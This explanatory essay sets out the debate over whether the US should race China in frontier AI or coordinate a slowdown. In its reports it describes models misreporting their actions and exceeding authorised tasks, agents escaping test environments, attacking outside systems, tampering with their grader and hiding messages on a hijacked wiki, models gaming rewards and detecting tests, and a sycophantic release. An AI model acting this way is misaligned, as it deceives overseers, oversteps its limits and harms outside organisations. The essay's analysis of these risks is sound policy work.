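# Racing to stay ahead of rivals or coordinating to slow down: the dispute over frontier AI and China

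## What do the two sides disagree about?

Politicians, executives and researchers disagree about what the United States should do with its lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few American companies build the leading models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Chinese companies are some months behind. Some think the greatest danger from advanced AI is that a hostile state will develop it first, so the United States must stay ahead. Others think the race itself is the danger, because it pushes every competitor to cut back on safety and makes war more likely.

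OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model illustrates the disagreement. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Nothing obliged a Chinese laboratory to hold back a model with similar problems.

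If the faults take months to fix, people who fear China most will see the delay as a drawback. They regard the faults as an engineering problem that OpenAI can contain with monitoring and restricted access. A lost lead, however, may never be regained, and they see no reason to expect more care from whoever takes it. They would therefore hold the model back only for as long as the lead would survive the delay. President Donald Trump is less open to delay. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he opposes calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins".

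People who fear the race look at the same test results and ask why anyone would be tempted to release such a model. Much of their answer is pressure from competitors, who have the same reason to hurry. They think holding Astra back was right but far from enough, because one company's restraint one autumn does not remove that pressure. It will still be there next year, when the next model will be more capable and its faults may be harder to spot.

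It was also an easier decision than some, because a laboratory that withholds a finished model still has the model. Anthropic gave up more in November 2026, when it delayed pre-training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Pre-training is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that no safety incident prompted the delay, that smaller-scale research continued, and that the company would extend the pause if its security work was not far enough along by January. If the American lead is about six or seven months, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) estimates, a six-week pause would use up only part of it. The decision would be harder if a safety problem took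 longer to solve than the lead lasts.

### AGI, ASI and compute

The stakes are high because AI may advance beyond slightly better chatbots to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive work as well as skilled humans, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them. Definitions of AGI vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires it to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. The page for *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* at CISAC, Stanford's security-studies centre, more loosely defines AGI as systems that equal or surpass humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. This variation helps explain why a few people think AGI has already arrived. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, gave even odds that AI would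 outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and forecasts have moved considerably earlier since then.

Compute is the computing power, chiefly from advanced chips, that developers need to train and run models. It gets special political attention because governments can count chips and stop them at a border, which is much harder to do with ideas. Anthropic's 2026 policy paper *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, named access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

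### Accidents, misuse and structure

People who discuss the dangers of AI have tended to divide them into misuse and accidents. Misuse is deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance by faking a video or turning a drone into a flying bomb. An accident is a system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the machine that failed. They wanted to add a structural perspective. Structural risk is harm that arises from the incentives and competition around AI, with no single culprit or fault.

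Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies. According to a prominent interpretation that historians still contest, this helped bring on a war that came largely from defensive moves and uncertainty.

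In a second case, from inside the industry, an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018. Investigators established that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but so would a workplace where a cautious car was not seen as a failure.

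Zwetsloot and Dafoe also describe how AI could in turn affect the structure. If AI made it possible to track a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, that rival could no longer count on being able to strike back after an attack. Even a government with purely defensive aims would then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, which could lead to nuclear war even if no autonomous weapons were involved.

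How a risk is classified strongly affects which policy looks sensible. If the harm comes from a bad actor, the remedy is to disarm or outpace that actor, and a hostile state is the most powerful bad actor. This reasoning supports chip controls, guards against theft, and building advanced AI first. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, gave Congress a version of this argument, saying that AI built in authoritarian nations will carry authoritarianism with it whatever its builders personally want, so America must prevail. People who take the structural perspective ask instead how much the risk would fall if one party behaved better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations it would hardly fall at all. They compare the problem to an avalanche, where it is more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. If they are right, the parties have to change their behaviour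 together.

Neither inference is conclusive. A very large American lead would also change the structure, since a developer with no close rival has less reason to hurry. And identifying the structure as the problem does not mean it can be changed. There is no authority above states to supply what Zwetsloot and Dafoe say international rules would need: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor them, and political means to punish anyone who crosses them.

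The categories also overlap. In a comment on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that "accident" often carries blame, as with Boeing's 737 MAX, while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Calling the race structural helps explain it, but can also excuse everyone in it. A company that knowingly released a deceptive model because a rival was close behind would be responding to its incentives, but it would also be negligent.

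### Why restraint is hard

Scholars of international relations have long studied the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even when neither state wants a fight. The dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defence from offence. Cyber operations are a good example, because the surest way to learn what a rival is planning is to break into its networks beforehand. AI that strengthens attackers would make such break-ins more tempting.

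Even calls for restraint can arouse suspicion. When American executives called for slower AI development in September 2026, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, described the call as an attempt to maintain market dominance.

Unilateral restraint means slowing or regulating at home without a matching commitment from a rival. The standard objection is that China would jump ahead, and some people who worry a great deal about safety agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called that argument "absolutely correct" in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk. *保安全还是保速度？* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, similarly describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. That label is disputed, because the situation may instead be a trust dilemma, in which a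 state would hold back if it were confident that its rival would, and defects only from fear.

### From racing to a moratorium

Racing means developing frontier AI as fast as possible to reach a capability before a rival, and some people would do it with no deliberate restraint. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, comes close to this position. It predicts that the power that innovates and spreads its technology fastest will win, and that heavy-handed attempts to slow China or preserve the American lead would probably backfire. So people who want to race do not always want to cut China off. Opponents of a slowdown also have different motives. 吕 lists the heads of Nvidia and Meta among the doubters, along with the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who is sceptical that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

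A second group wants to stay ahead and use part of the lead for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner set out this idea in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, where he wrote of "cashing in" part of a healthy lead. In his plan, the United States is well ahead when AI begins to do AI research and progress accelerates. It uses some of its margin to work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It still wins the race, and then offers China a safety regime from a position of strength. Clark and Amodei also belong in this group. Clark told Congress that winning the race is necessary and that the risks need dealing with. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposes pacing, which means running development below its maximum speed without stopping it, though Amodei writes that the lead over China limits how far the democracies can slow down among themselves.

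Rendall and colleagues argue that Aschenbrenner's plan has large gaps. It requires the United States to reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and then to intimidate or disarm Beijing at a tolerable cost. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of one. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* makes a related criticism of Amodei, who asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible in principle, because chip controls could add the months that slower development uses up. Much then depends on how China responds to the controls.

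ChinaTalk's analysis argues for a unilateral American slowdown. Chinese laboratories advance partly by drafting, a cycling term used here for all the ways a follower saves effort by trailing a leader. One way is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If American laboratories hold back their new models, Chinese laboratories have less to learn from and slow down too. The analysis concedes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead if it restricted its laboratories' compute or methods, but probably not all of it. If so, Washington could regulate without waiting for Beijing.

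Others favour a verifiable agreement to slow down, so that neither country has to trust the other's word. Rendall and colleagues ask whether anyone could verify such a deal, and whether states would accept the monitoring it needs. They put more hope in joint research on AI safety, which they think might succeed even if other initiatives fail. They argue that no state gains from its rival losing control of a superintelligence, and note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An agreement on safety research would not itself limit the speed of development, though. Kumari reports Amodei's view that a deal to limit the overall rate of progress substantially would be much harder to reach than narrower ones, because the incentive to cheat could be enormous.

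The most far-reaching proposal is a moratorium, an agreed or imposed halt to a defined kind of AI development. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a pause on giant AI experiments in a 2023 open letter. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that this objection doesn't apply to today's models. Rendall and colleagues argue that better algorithms will probably allow people to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run, and that a ban that relies on monitoring large stocks of chips would then stop working.

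### Facts and values

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the same few things, including the chance of losing control of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements by what they predict. Believers in the "dominance" and "extinction" doctrines largely agree that ASI may come soon and will be enormously powerful, but they disagree about whether its operators could control it. Those who think they could see the forecast as a reason to hurry, while those who think they couldn't see it as a reason to stop. The third camp, "replacement", expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the military balance or ending civilisation.

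The evidence on control is thin. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. That figure doesn't measure the risk of catastrophe, because an AI that seeks power may fail to take it. An episode in summer 2026 provides more concrete evidence. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers they had not been told to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei takes this as a warning that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. The episode is good evidence that developers do not fully control their current systems. How much it shows about superintelligence depends on whether safety methods improve faster than the models do, and people on both sides are guessing about that.

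The value of a lead is just as uncertain. If AI can automate AI research, a small lead might compound into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the leader could dominate all rivals. Amadori and colleagues describe this as the core of the dominance view. The political scientist James Fearon argues instead that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence, and others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginally better model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances are left out of the argument. If a lead of a few months decides little, losing it would not be a disaster, and there is less reason to race for it.

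The two sides also disagree about how China will behave. Amodei expects Chinese projects to move ahead if American companies slow by more than their lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing for superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions, and they warn that talk of a race could provoke one. The blogger thezvi likewise argues, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to superintelligence itself in order to set a good example.

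Even if the two sides agreed on all of this, they would still disagree about values. Two people might both put the risk of losing control at ten per cent and choose differently, because one regards permanent rule by an authoritarian power as nearly as bad as extinction. In a 2025 strategy paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials will reason the same way about AI and accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seems worse. Those who reason this way also assume that an American victory would be a victory for freedom. Rendall and colleagues are not sure of that, since a monopoly on superintelligence could serve a would-be dictator in Washington as well as one in Beijing.

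## What is feared if a rival develops advanced AI first?

Those who most fear a rival's AI generally expect AI to speed up AI research, so that a lead of a few months grows into a large gap in ability. They think this gap will bring military, cyber and economic power, which a hostile government will use to coerce other countries or to make its own rule permanent.

Trump generally states the conclusion without the reasoning. In a September post, he wrote "whoever wins AI, wins!", called a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needs, and alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleases only China (Anews, *Trump says US has vast regulatory power over AI firms*, 2026). Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had given the reasoning two years earlier in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a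 chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), two philosophers who reject racing, identify four assumptions in the case for it: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security depends on who gains that advantage; and some other state is racing too, or soon will be. The argument doesn't depend on the rival's ideology, because a foreign state that could dominate all others would be a grave threat whatever its system of government. But it does require an advantage far greater than having the best army.

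### How months could become decades

Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, working day and night. He thinks that if a government set them to work on weapons, they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. It had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, none of which were miraculous. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

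If a century of progress took ten years, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress that separated the armies in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would equal only five years. For a six-month lead to match the Gulf War gap, military technology would have to advance about forty times faster than normal. Aschenbrenner says that a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, but for a different reason. The first superintelligences might be enough to give a decisive advantage before anyone deployed them widely, if they could hack a rival's forces into paralysis or direct small drone swarms that threatened every one of its leaders.

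Some evidence supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. In the 2023 expert survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half the participants gave at least even odds that technology in general would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics answer that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. AI research happens largely on computers, so it can speed up long before anyone can build submarines or drones faster.

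Aschenbrenner expects AI to remove that bottleneck too, by solving robotics. Robots would build factories that build more robots, the economy might grow by tens of per cent a year, and within a decade the leader's output would be far larger than everyone else's. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a slower route to the same outcome, in which automation lowers costs across many industries and the extra GDP pays for a larger military.

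### Hostility, carelessness and theft

A rival's government could deliberately use its advanced AI to do harm, the AI's developers could lose control of it, or someone could steal it or pass it on. Developing advanced AI first helps much more with some of these dangers than with others.

Aschenbrenner fears that a dictatorship could deliberately use advanced AI to secure its power at home. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup. Robots programmed to obey one leader would do neither, and AI systems could assess every citizen for dissent, using lie detection that almost never failed. No past dictatorship was permanent, but he thinks one with superintelligence might be. He admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but judges it by its record, including its detention of a million Uyghurs, its crushing of Hong Kong's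 freedoms and its threats against Taiwan. He also says he does not know which values are right, and defends democracy because it lets people correct their mistakes.

Amodei has long held a milder version of this view. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* for the claim that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) lists global totalitarianism among the main risks of AI and calls for strict export controls on critical hardware and legal limits on AI-powered surveillance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. Even in his September essay calling for slower development, he writes that not building AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers.

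Aschenbrenner's plan for an American victory would protect other countries from China, but victory would not by itself free anyone in China. The Party could still use the second-best AI in the world to police its own population with robots. To prevent this, the United States would have to use its lead to deny China the technology or demand political change in return for it, and Aschenbrenner proposes neither. Once American victory is certain, he would offer Beijing a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs.

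Carelessness is a separate problem, because a government with no aggressive plans could still build a system it can't control. Aschenbrenner worries that China might steal an American model that can do AI research and then overtake the United States by taking less care with it. Coming first gives little protection, since a careless laboratory that comes second can still cause a disaster. The leader would have to use its advantage to stop the laggard, build defences against its mistakes, or help it to be careful. Only the last is compatible with treating the laggard as a partner, and it would be reckless towards a government bent on conquest, so the choice depends partly on whether one thinks China is aggressive or merely careless.

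Theft can give dangerous abilities to people who could never have developed them. According to American assessments that Aschenbrenner quotes, North Korea has a national bioweapons programme but limited ability to genetically engineer biological products. A stolen superintelligence might remove that limit. James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI can defeat nuclear deterrence, also worries most about this danger. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he expects AGI to help terrorists and small groups more than great powers. He writes that if AGI let anyone design an infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Faster development makes this danger worse unless security keeps up, because the leader's models are the most worth stealing.

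### Why a leader might be safer

Aschenbrenner would give up some of the United States' lead for safety. He thinks the country may have to stop for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that its systems are safe, or move much of its compute from making them more capable to making them controllable. It could do that with a two-year lead, but a two-month lead would leave no margin, and fear of China would push it to keep going.

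He has little hope for a treaty. When the superpowers reduced their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side almost nothing. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a secret crash programme could give a country that decisive lead. He therefore wants America to win first and then offer terms, much as it offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs.

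This is a serious argument, and it explains why some people who are very worried about safety also want the United States to stay ahead. A rival that is two years behind can't take advantage of a delay the way one that is level could. But the lead might never be used for safety, for several reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as letting the goal of being first drive one's decisions, which includes avoiding rules that would slow one down. A government that had behaved like that for years would have to reverse course just when it seemed closest to winning. It would also need to know how far behind its rival was, when the rival had every reason to hide its progress.

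Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead is well under a year, it can't provide that much time by itself. The rest would have to come from slowing China down or getting China to agree to wait.

Another safety argument for speed is that researchers learn more about controlling powerful systems when they have such systems to study, and that those systems may also do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next one replaces it, and that tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use to a developer who cannot stop when a model fails them. Their reply works well against racing all the way to superintelligence, but less well against hurrying through the less dangerous stages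 and then waiting a long time just before reaching it. The second plan is closer to what Aschenbrenner has in mind, but it depends on someone recognising when to stop and being willing to do so.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could disarm even a nuclear power. Better sensors would find the country's quietest submarines and its mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage its weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile it had left. The legal think tank LawAI is unsure whether he is right, but says that if he is, the first country to develop AGI could soon be the only one with nuclear weapons, free to demand tribute or annex territory.

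Fearon disagrees. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all of its enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. Suppose there were 200 targets, and the attacker had a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one independently. There would still be about an 18 per cent chance that at least one survived, and one might be enough to destroy a city. The attacker would not even know whether the 99.9 per cent was right, because the test data would not exist, and Fearon argues that cleverness can't make up for that.

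The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and move its weapons at random, since even a superintelligence cannot predict random moves it has no information about. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake. Missile defence also does not stop bombs delivered by other means. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and asks why they could not do the same with small nuclear devices.

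Fearon thinks nuclear weapons break the link between wealth and conquest. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and the United States, despite its vast superiority, has not persuaded it to give them up. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

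One good reply from supporters of racing is that nobody can list everything a mind far beyond ours might invent. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that superintelligence might produce a wonder weapon that disables an enemy's command systems and outperforms everything the enemy has, and quotes a comparison with the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. Fearon answers that if we may imagine any power that physics permits, including mind control, then no defence is possible and no policy makes sense. Racing would not make sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. This is a fair point about how to argue, but it does not show that the wonder weapon is impossible. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance that sole possession of superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage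 below 10 per cent. That is one person's judgement, but even a 10 per cent chance of world domination would be large.

The other reply is that a state can do a great deal of harm without conquering a nuclear power. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AGI could help an attacker take territory from them. He also accepts that better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided advantage in cyber operations could matter greatly in the short run. His argument gives Americans good reason not to fear occupation, but it offers Taiwan much less reassurance.

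### Thieves and factories

A decisive advantage also requires a large and lasting lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that no single step in capability would be enough. The thirtieth generation of AI might be able to dominate the fifteenth but not the twenty-ninth, in which case a rival could stay slightly behind indefinitely and remain safe.

A rival could stay close to the leader by stealing its technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They thought reaching level four would take much longer than a few months. Some people object that a thief would lack the practical know-how to use what it stole, but Aschenbrenner thinks an engineer could explain the essential recipe in an hour-long phone call. He concludes that the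 laboratories must adopt strict security, and he also proposes a government project.

But if leads are so easy to steal, China might not be able to keep one either, so there would be less to fear from its getting there first. This argument is weaker if a Chinese state project would guard its secrets better than American companies do. A rival that could not steal a lead might resort to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a state facing permanent subjection would consider attacking the leader's data centres. They think it plausible that sabotage or a military strike would almost immediately halt work at the centre it hit.

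A country with the best AI model still has to put it to use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI advances are unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Fearon similarly thinks the greatest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to transform its arms industry, and that success will depend mostly on government and society. Thousands of officials, managers and officers would have to change what they do, and many would disagree about how.

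Aschenbrenner answers this with robot factories, but industry gives little reason for confidence in an American win. He himself notes that China added about as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total. If industry matters most, a few months' lead in models will not make up for a shortage of power stations. His best response is that sufficiently advanced AI would build the power stations too. That may be true eventually, but a follower would have time to catch up while the leader was still building them.

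People who doubt that the race will be decisive can still prepare for the possibility that they are wrong. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The plan does not aim to win the race or slow it. It would be useful whoever was ahead, which is a considerable advantage when nobody can be sure who will be. It would fail if a wonder weapon proved possible and arrived before the countermeasures.

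### Would the winner control its AI?

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, alliances and armies irrelevant. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence that escaped human control might become the dominant power, rather than either country.

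The worry is a particular problem for the decisive-advantage argument, because the replies to Fearon depend on extraordinary AI. Ordinary improvements in sensors and drones probably won't defeat a nuclear arsenal. An AI that could find every submarine, penetrate every network and invent weapons nobody has imagined might, but it would also be extremely hard to supervise. The American government needs a system that can overpower China but is obedient enough not to turn on the government itself. Even a safe system might be no use for conquest. Delaney suggests that developers could prevent domination by building AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others.

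Few serious advocates of racing deny that advanced AI would be dangerous even if their side won. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" to win the AGI race while accepting that existential risks would remain for any winner. Aschenbrenner expects extreme danger during the intelligence explosion and thinks a healthy lead is the best chance of surviving it. Their strongest reply is that if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, they would rather it were a country with a free press, independent courts and time to spare. That reply depends heavily on the assumption that someone will build it regardless. Aschenbrenner tells Americans to assume that China will make an all-out effort. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that treating AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous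 world he describes more likely.

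## How could the race itself cause a catastrophe?

People who oppose racing think it could end in catastrophe even if every company and government involved wanted to avoid one. Developers in a hurry might cut back on testing and lose control of their AI. Governments afraid of being overtaken might start a war, or hand decisions to machines that start one by mistake. Rivals who keep their work secret might not share a discovery that would have prevented an accident. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out most of this argument in July 2025, and Rendall and colleagues extended it in October 2026. The papers share two authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

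### Cutting corners on safety

Suppose two laboratories are each about to finish a powerful new model, and thorough testing would take three months. If only one of them does the tests, it loses customers, investors and perhaps a strategic lead. Both know this, so both shorten the tests. Each might prefer that everyone test properly, but neither can bring that about alone. This race to the bottom can happen as easily among people who take the danger seriously as among people who don't. In a formal model from RAND, the incentive to speed up lasts until rivals find some way of coordinating.

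Competitive pressure matters because making a model more capable doesn't automatically make it safe. Rendall and colleagues think that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for results, but the reward only roughly matches what people want, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn it. A model may also behave well in training for reasons its developers don't know, then behave differently elsewhere. Frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behavior in response. The worst case is a superintelligence with the wrong goals. It could be dangerous even without being hostile, because gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help it achieve almost any goal.

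Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why speed matters. Safety research raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely, while ordinary AI research raises the level it has reached. Evaluations measure how close the developer is to the safe limit. If the next AI model would exceed that limit, the developer has to wait until safety research catches up. A developer in a race can't easily wait, and it also has reason to move researchers and AI systems from safety work to capabilities.

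Even developers who all want to be careful will disagree about what is safe, and then the least cautious one decides for everybody. If ten developers each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and made their mistakes independently, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one went ahead. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects probably lacked the compute to build a dangerous system, but methods that need less compute could change that.

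The harm from haste depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, even a hurried developer will probably manage it. If it is impossible, extra time helps only if people use it to decide against building superintelligence. Haste does the most harm if alignment is solvable but takes a few years longer than a race allows. Nobody knows which of these is true. In a 2023 review quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Rose Hadshar found no grounds for extreme confidence either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat.

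Solving alignment would not remove the competitive pressure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear a gradual handover in which every AI does what its owner wants, but companies and governments delegate more and more decisions to AI because those that keep people in charge fall behind. Eventually people might be unable to take those decisions back. Rapid change could also disrupt so many institutions at once that society never recovers. Preventing these outcomes would take laws and agreements as well as technical research, and faster AI progress does not speed up lawmaking much.

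### What competition has done so far

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that companies were already cutting corners in 2025. Their published accounts typically described a few days or weeks of external testing, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a model for many months. Better procedures explain some of the difference, but Brundage argues that they don't explain all of it, because companies were still releasing models with faults that were known or easy to discover. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that pandered to its users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding systems cheated on programming problems. These cases give his argument some support, although newer models are also more complicated and have more ways to go wrong.

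Anthropic's safety policy is clearer evidence, because the company cited competition as its reason for changing it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

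Anthropic's new commitments depend on what its competitors are doing. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it stops believing it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until it can do the same. It does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is equally advanced, which is when the pressure to cut corners on safety would be greatest.

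The change may be smaller than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had pushed for the new policy, points out that Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Brundage found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had kept the same option. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it delayed pre-training its next model.

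Still, a promise to pause is worth more to outsiders than the freedom to pause. Anthropic also conceded in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". If its explanation is sincere, expecting rivals to be careless was enough to make it weaken the promise. A sceptic might add that any company would like to drop an expensive promise, and that competition provides a respectable excuse.

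The incidents of summer 2026 show loss of control on a small scale. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, recounts that OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments, attacked Hugging Face and took over a German software wiki, which they used as a message board. They also took American census data and reposted data from the financial regulator. In Australia, they got into a New South Wales parks app and non-public Medicare statistics. By late October, OpenAI had warned over 100 organisations about such activity.

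In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported another pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release have delayed at least one laboratory by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might be no slower overall.

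If he is right, the race to the bottom is less inevitable than it sounds, because a company that wants to win has a selfish reason to avoid accidents. OpenAI did stop while its competitors were still working. But this incentive depends on accidents that people notice and survive. It protects much less against a first accident too severe to recover from, or one that mostly harms people outside the company.

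The incidents do not show that rivalry with China was to blame. OpenAI's closest competitors are American, and they would still compete if China had no AI industry. It is also unclear whether competition of any kind was responsible. The training method is known to produce models that break rules to earn a reward, so a laboratory with no rivals might have produced them too. To establish that competition was responsible, one would need to know which safeguards OpenAI left out for lack of time and whether they would have prevented the incidents.

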